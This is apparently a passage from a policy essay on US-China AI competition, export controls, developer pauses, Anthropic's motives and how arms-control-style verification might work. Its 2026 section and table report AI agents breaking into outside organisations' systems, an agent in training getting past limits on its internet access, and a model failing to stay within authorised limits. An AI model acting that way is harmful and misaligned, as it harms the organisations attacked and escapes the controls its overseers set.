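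The leaders could also hold finished models back for longer, which would leave Chinese developers with older models to copy. According to ChinaTalk, this would probably preserve the lead, but it would slow releases, not research. Elon Musk apparently had something similar in mind when he endorsed Amodei's proposal. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow but companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

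### Would anyone spend the lead?

Nobody has said how large a lead would be enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could relax, and getting no clear answer. Amodei's call for a lead "as large as possible" doesn't set a threshold either, and Chhabra (2025) asked for the same when testifying to the Senate as Anthropic's head of national security policy.

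Qian argues that the obstacle to slowing down is more psychological than technical. Chinese models have consistently trailed on general measures of capability, but people keep citing China's engineers, electricity or data as proof that it is about to catch up. Qian finds these advantages weaker than they look. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, for example, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, and cheap electricity can't replace missing chips. A wider gap won't remove the fear that China is about to catch up if that fear doesn't depend on the size of the gap.

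Officials have already used the US lead to argue for speed. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said the United States was six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts". In September, Trump rejected calls for a slowdown.

A lead over China also doesn't reduce competition among American companies. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, OpenAI was about a month behind with a comparable model. If Anthropic had then slowed down by six months, OpenAI would have overtaken it long before any Chinese company caught up. Chip controls don't reduce that pressure, and they may add to it if American companies compete for customers whom Chinese developers can no longer serve. This is presumably why Amodei wants companies to coordinate, though he concedes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

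Trying to secure a lead may also make the race more dangerous. Gilad Abiri argued in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that countries that give up safety rules to get ahead will soon lose their lead, because AI methods spread quickly, but will still face the risks. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, adds that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it has little time left to act. He cites a 2025 report which warned that Chinese leaders might act against Taiwan, or disrupt American AI work, before the advantage became permanent. That warning is speculation about how a government would behave in a crisis, but there has already been a milder reaction. The state-run Global Times called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook", according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

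Beijing can also retaliate, because it supplies rare earths that American manufacturers need for missiles and drones. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* describes this as the main reason Washington has to be careful about tighter restrictions. The security of a lead that relies on controls therefore depends on the government's willingness to keep them.

### Is China sprinting?

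Astral Codex Ten argued in November 2025 that if China isn't trying to reach the most powerful AI first, the United States could slow down without much risk, and tighter controls would add little to its safety. According to the post, China plans to follow quickly. It expects to need about ten years to catch up in chips, accepts models a year or two behind in the meantime, and hopes to win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner than the Americans do.

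China's spending fits this description fairly well. Its national programmes aim to bring AI into manufacturing, health care and government services, according to Brookings. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Amazon, Microsoft, Google's parent and Meta spent far more than that in 2025 alone. Six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips also fits the description.

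But a low budget doesn't prove a lack of ambition. Chinese developers may spend less because they can't get the chips, in which case the controls partly explain why they don't seem to be racing. Beijing could also change its mind if American systems began to improve themselves rapidly. Anthropic describes the Chinese government as highly motivated to lead in AI.

The argument for controls also depends on when very powerful AI arrives. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei makes only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that Amodei expects tighter restrictions to widen the American lead over the next three to five years. If very powerful AI arrives within that time, the leading developers will have their lead when they need it. If it takes fifteen years, China may by then have its own chip industry, which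 the controls will have helped to build by leaving so many customers to Chinese chip makers. In that case, the United States would have used up its advantage before the dangerous period began.

### What developers did in 2026

Anthropic once promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. In February 2026 it dropped that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it takes as its models improve. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

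Anthropic thus treats a lead as a condition for stopping, as the argument for a protected lead requires. But the condition applies to American competitors as well as Chinese ones, so with OpenAI a month behind, perfect controls on China would not have met it. Under such a policy, a lead also only makes a pause possible, and the company still has to decide that the danger justifies one.

Both companies did halt some work that summer, after their agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

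| Developer | What happened | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Its agents attacked Hugging Face in July | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for models it planned to release | Two weeks; its largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| Anthropic, August | Its models breached three organisations during security tests | Outside cyber evaluations and riskier kinds of reinforcement learning | Several weeks |
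| OpenAI, September | An agent in training got past limits on its internet access | Other training, testing and running of its most capable models with tools | Until OpenAI is confident in additional safeguards |

Rivals kept introducing models after the incident that led to OpenAI's second pause. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two days later, on 22 September, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon eight days after that. OpenAI's August pause did not keep it from starting to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The September pause came with a greater commercial sacrifice, since OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

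These were real interruptions to frontier capability work and had nothing to do with lost sales, but they are poor evidence that a lead makes developers cautious. American developers had been months ahead of China for years without stopping. That changed in the summer of 2026, after their own systems had attacked outsiders. OpenAI then stopped even though Anthropic was close enough to overtake it, which suggests that a developer can pause for a few weeks without a protected lead. Slowing down for a year would set a developer back much further, and a protected lead might matter more there.

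In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. Outsiders can't easily check this, because nobody knows what the company would have earned otherwise. He still called a full pause infeasible and undesirable, but he proposed legislation with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He would have little need for such a law if he thought a lead over China was enough to make companies slow down.

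### Who profits from holding China back?

Amodei made his September appeal while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, and questions whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Limiting every developer's pace tends to keep the leader in front. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not require developers to sacrifice "commercial advantage".

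Restrictions on China benefit American developers more directly. Kumari cites data from one measurement platform in which Chinese models could handle about three quarters of engineering tasks at roughly a fifth of the cost of American ones. A developer facing this competition gains if its rivals run short of chips, and also gains if the chips go to American data centres instead. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra said that American hardware should not help Chinese data centres reach the frontier or "compete with U.S. companies". China's Commerce Ministry accuses the United States of seeking a monopoly in AI.

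Amodei replied as early as January 2025 that controls are not a way to avoid competition, because American companies will still need better models than Chinese ones. He wrote that he wanted to prevent authoritarian governments from gaining military dominance, not to deny their people the benefits of AI. Anthropic can also point to the Chinese-owned customers it gave up in 2025.

That sacrifice makes it hard to believe that the company's position is purely commercial. Commercial motives may still play a part, since Anthropic could easily afford the loss and stands to gain much more if Chinese developers fall behind. The motive matters mainly for predicting what the company would do with a comfortable lead. It would slow down if it wanted time for safety, but if it wanted its competitors' customers, it would take them and have more money, and more reason, to build the next model. Either motive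 would lead it to lobby for the same controls today, so its lobbying isn't evidence for one over the other. Accepting binding limits on its own speed would be better evidence of its motive.

### If both governments restrict exports

If the American and Chinese governments both kept their developers from serving foreign customers, the two sides might have less to gain from competing. In the contest described earlier, when the prize shrinks by 30 percent for both rivals, each cuts its effort by 30 percent.

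For now, though, such limits would mostly divide a market that is already divided, since Anthropic and OpenAI don't sell in China. American and Chinese developers compete for customers in other countries, and China's draft rule would leave most of those customers free to use Chinese models online. Even if the market split completely, OpenAI and Anthropic would still compete with each other for American customers, as Alibaba and DeepSeek would for Chinese ones.

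A split would do even less to slow the military side of the race. If each government fears what the other could do with a stronger system, that fear will remain after foreign sales end. In the earlier contest, lost sales had half as much effect when the harm from losing was as large as the prize. The two countries would also know less about each other's models once they stopped using them, and might assume the worst.

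To lower the military stake, the two governments would have to agree on limits and be able to check them. According to Kumari's summary, Amodei would accept an agreement only if it came with strong verification, or was narrow enough that a breach could not give the other side an overwhelming military advantage. The options he discusses range from bans on certain dangerous uses, through joint testing for severe risks and a global standards body, to a limit on how fast AI may improve itself. He thinks a broad limit on the pace of AI would be much harder to achieve, because each side could gain so much by cheating.

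How good the checks must be depends on that gain. Suppose that a country gains G by cheating undetected and loses P if it is caught. It will keep the agreement if the chance of detection is above

G/(G + P).

If P, the loss from being caught, is 3 and secret racing would bring a gain of 9, inspectors must catch cheats at least 75 percent of the time. If breaking a narrow ban would bring a gain of only 1, 25 percent is enough. A modest agreement can therefore survive with inspection too weak to sustain a general slowdown.

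Amodei argued in January 2025 that a country can hide the purchase of $1 billion worth of chips but could hardly hide $10 billion worth. Because purchases that large are hard to hide, inspectors could count large data centres. They would find it much harder to tell whether the chips inside were being used to serve customers or to improve the next model, unless they also had people in the companies, as Amodei wants for American developers. It is doubtful that Beijing would admit such people, or that Washington would admit Chinese ones.

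So far, the two countries have taken only steps at the easy end of that range. After Xi Jinping's visit in September 2026, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. Amodei welcomed this, but he wants the United States to keep its chip controls in place while it negotiates. Anthropic believes China will engage more seriously on safety when the United States is far ahead. But Chinese officials could just as well conclude that agreeing to limit progress while China is behind and short of chips would keep it behind.
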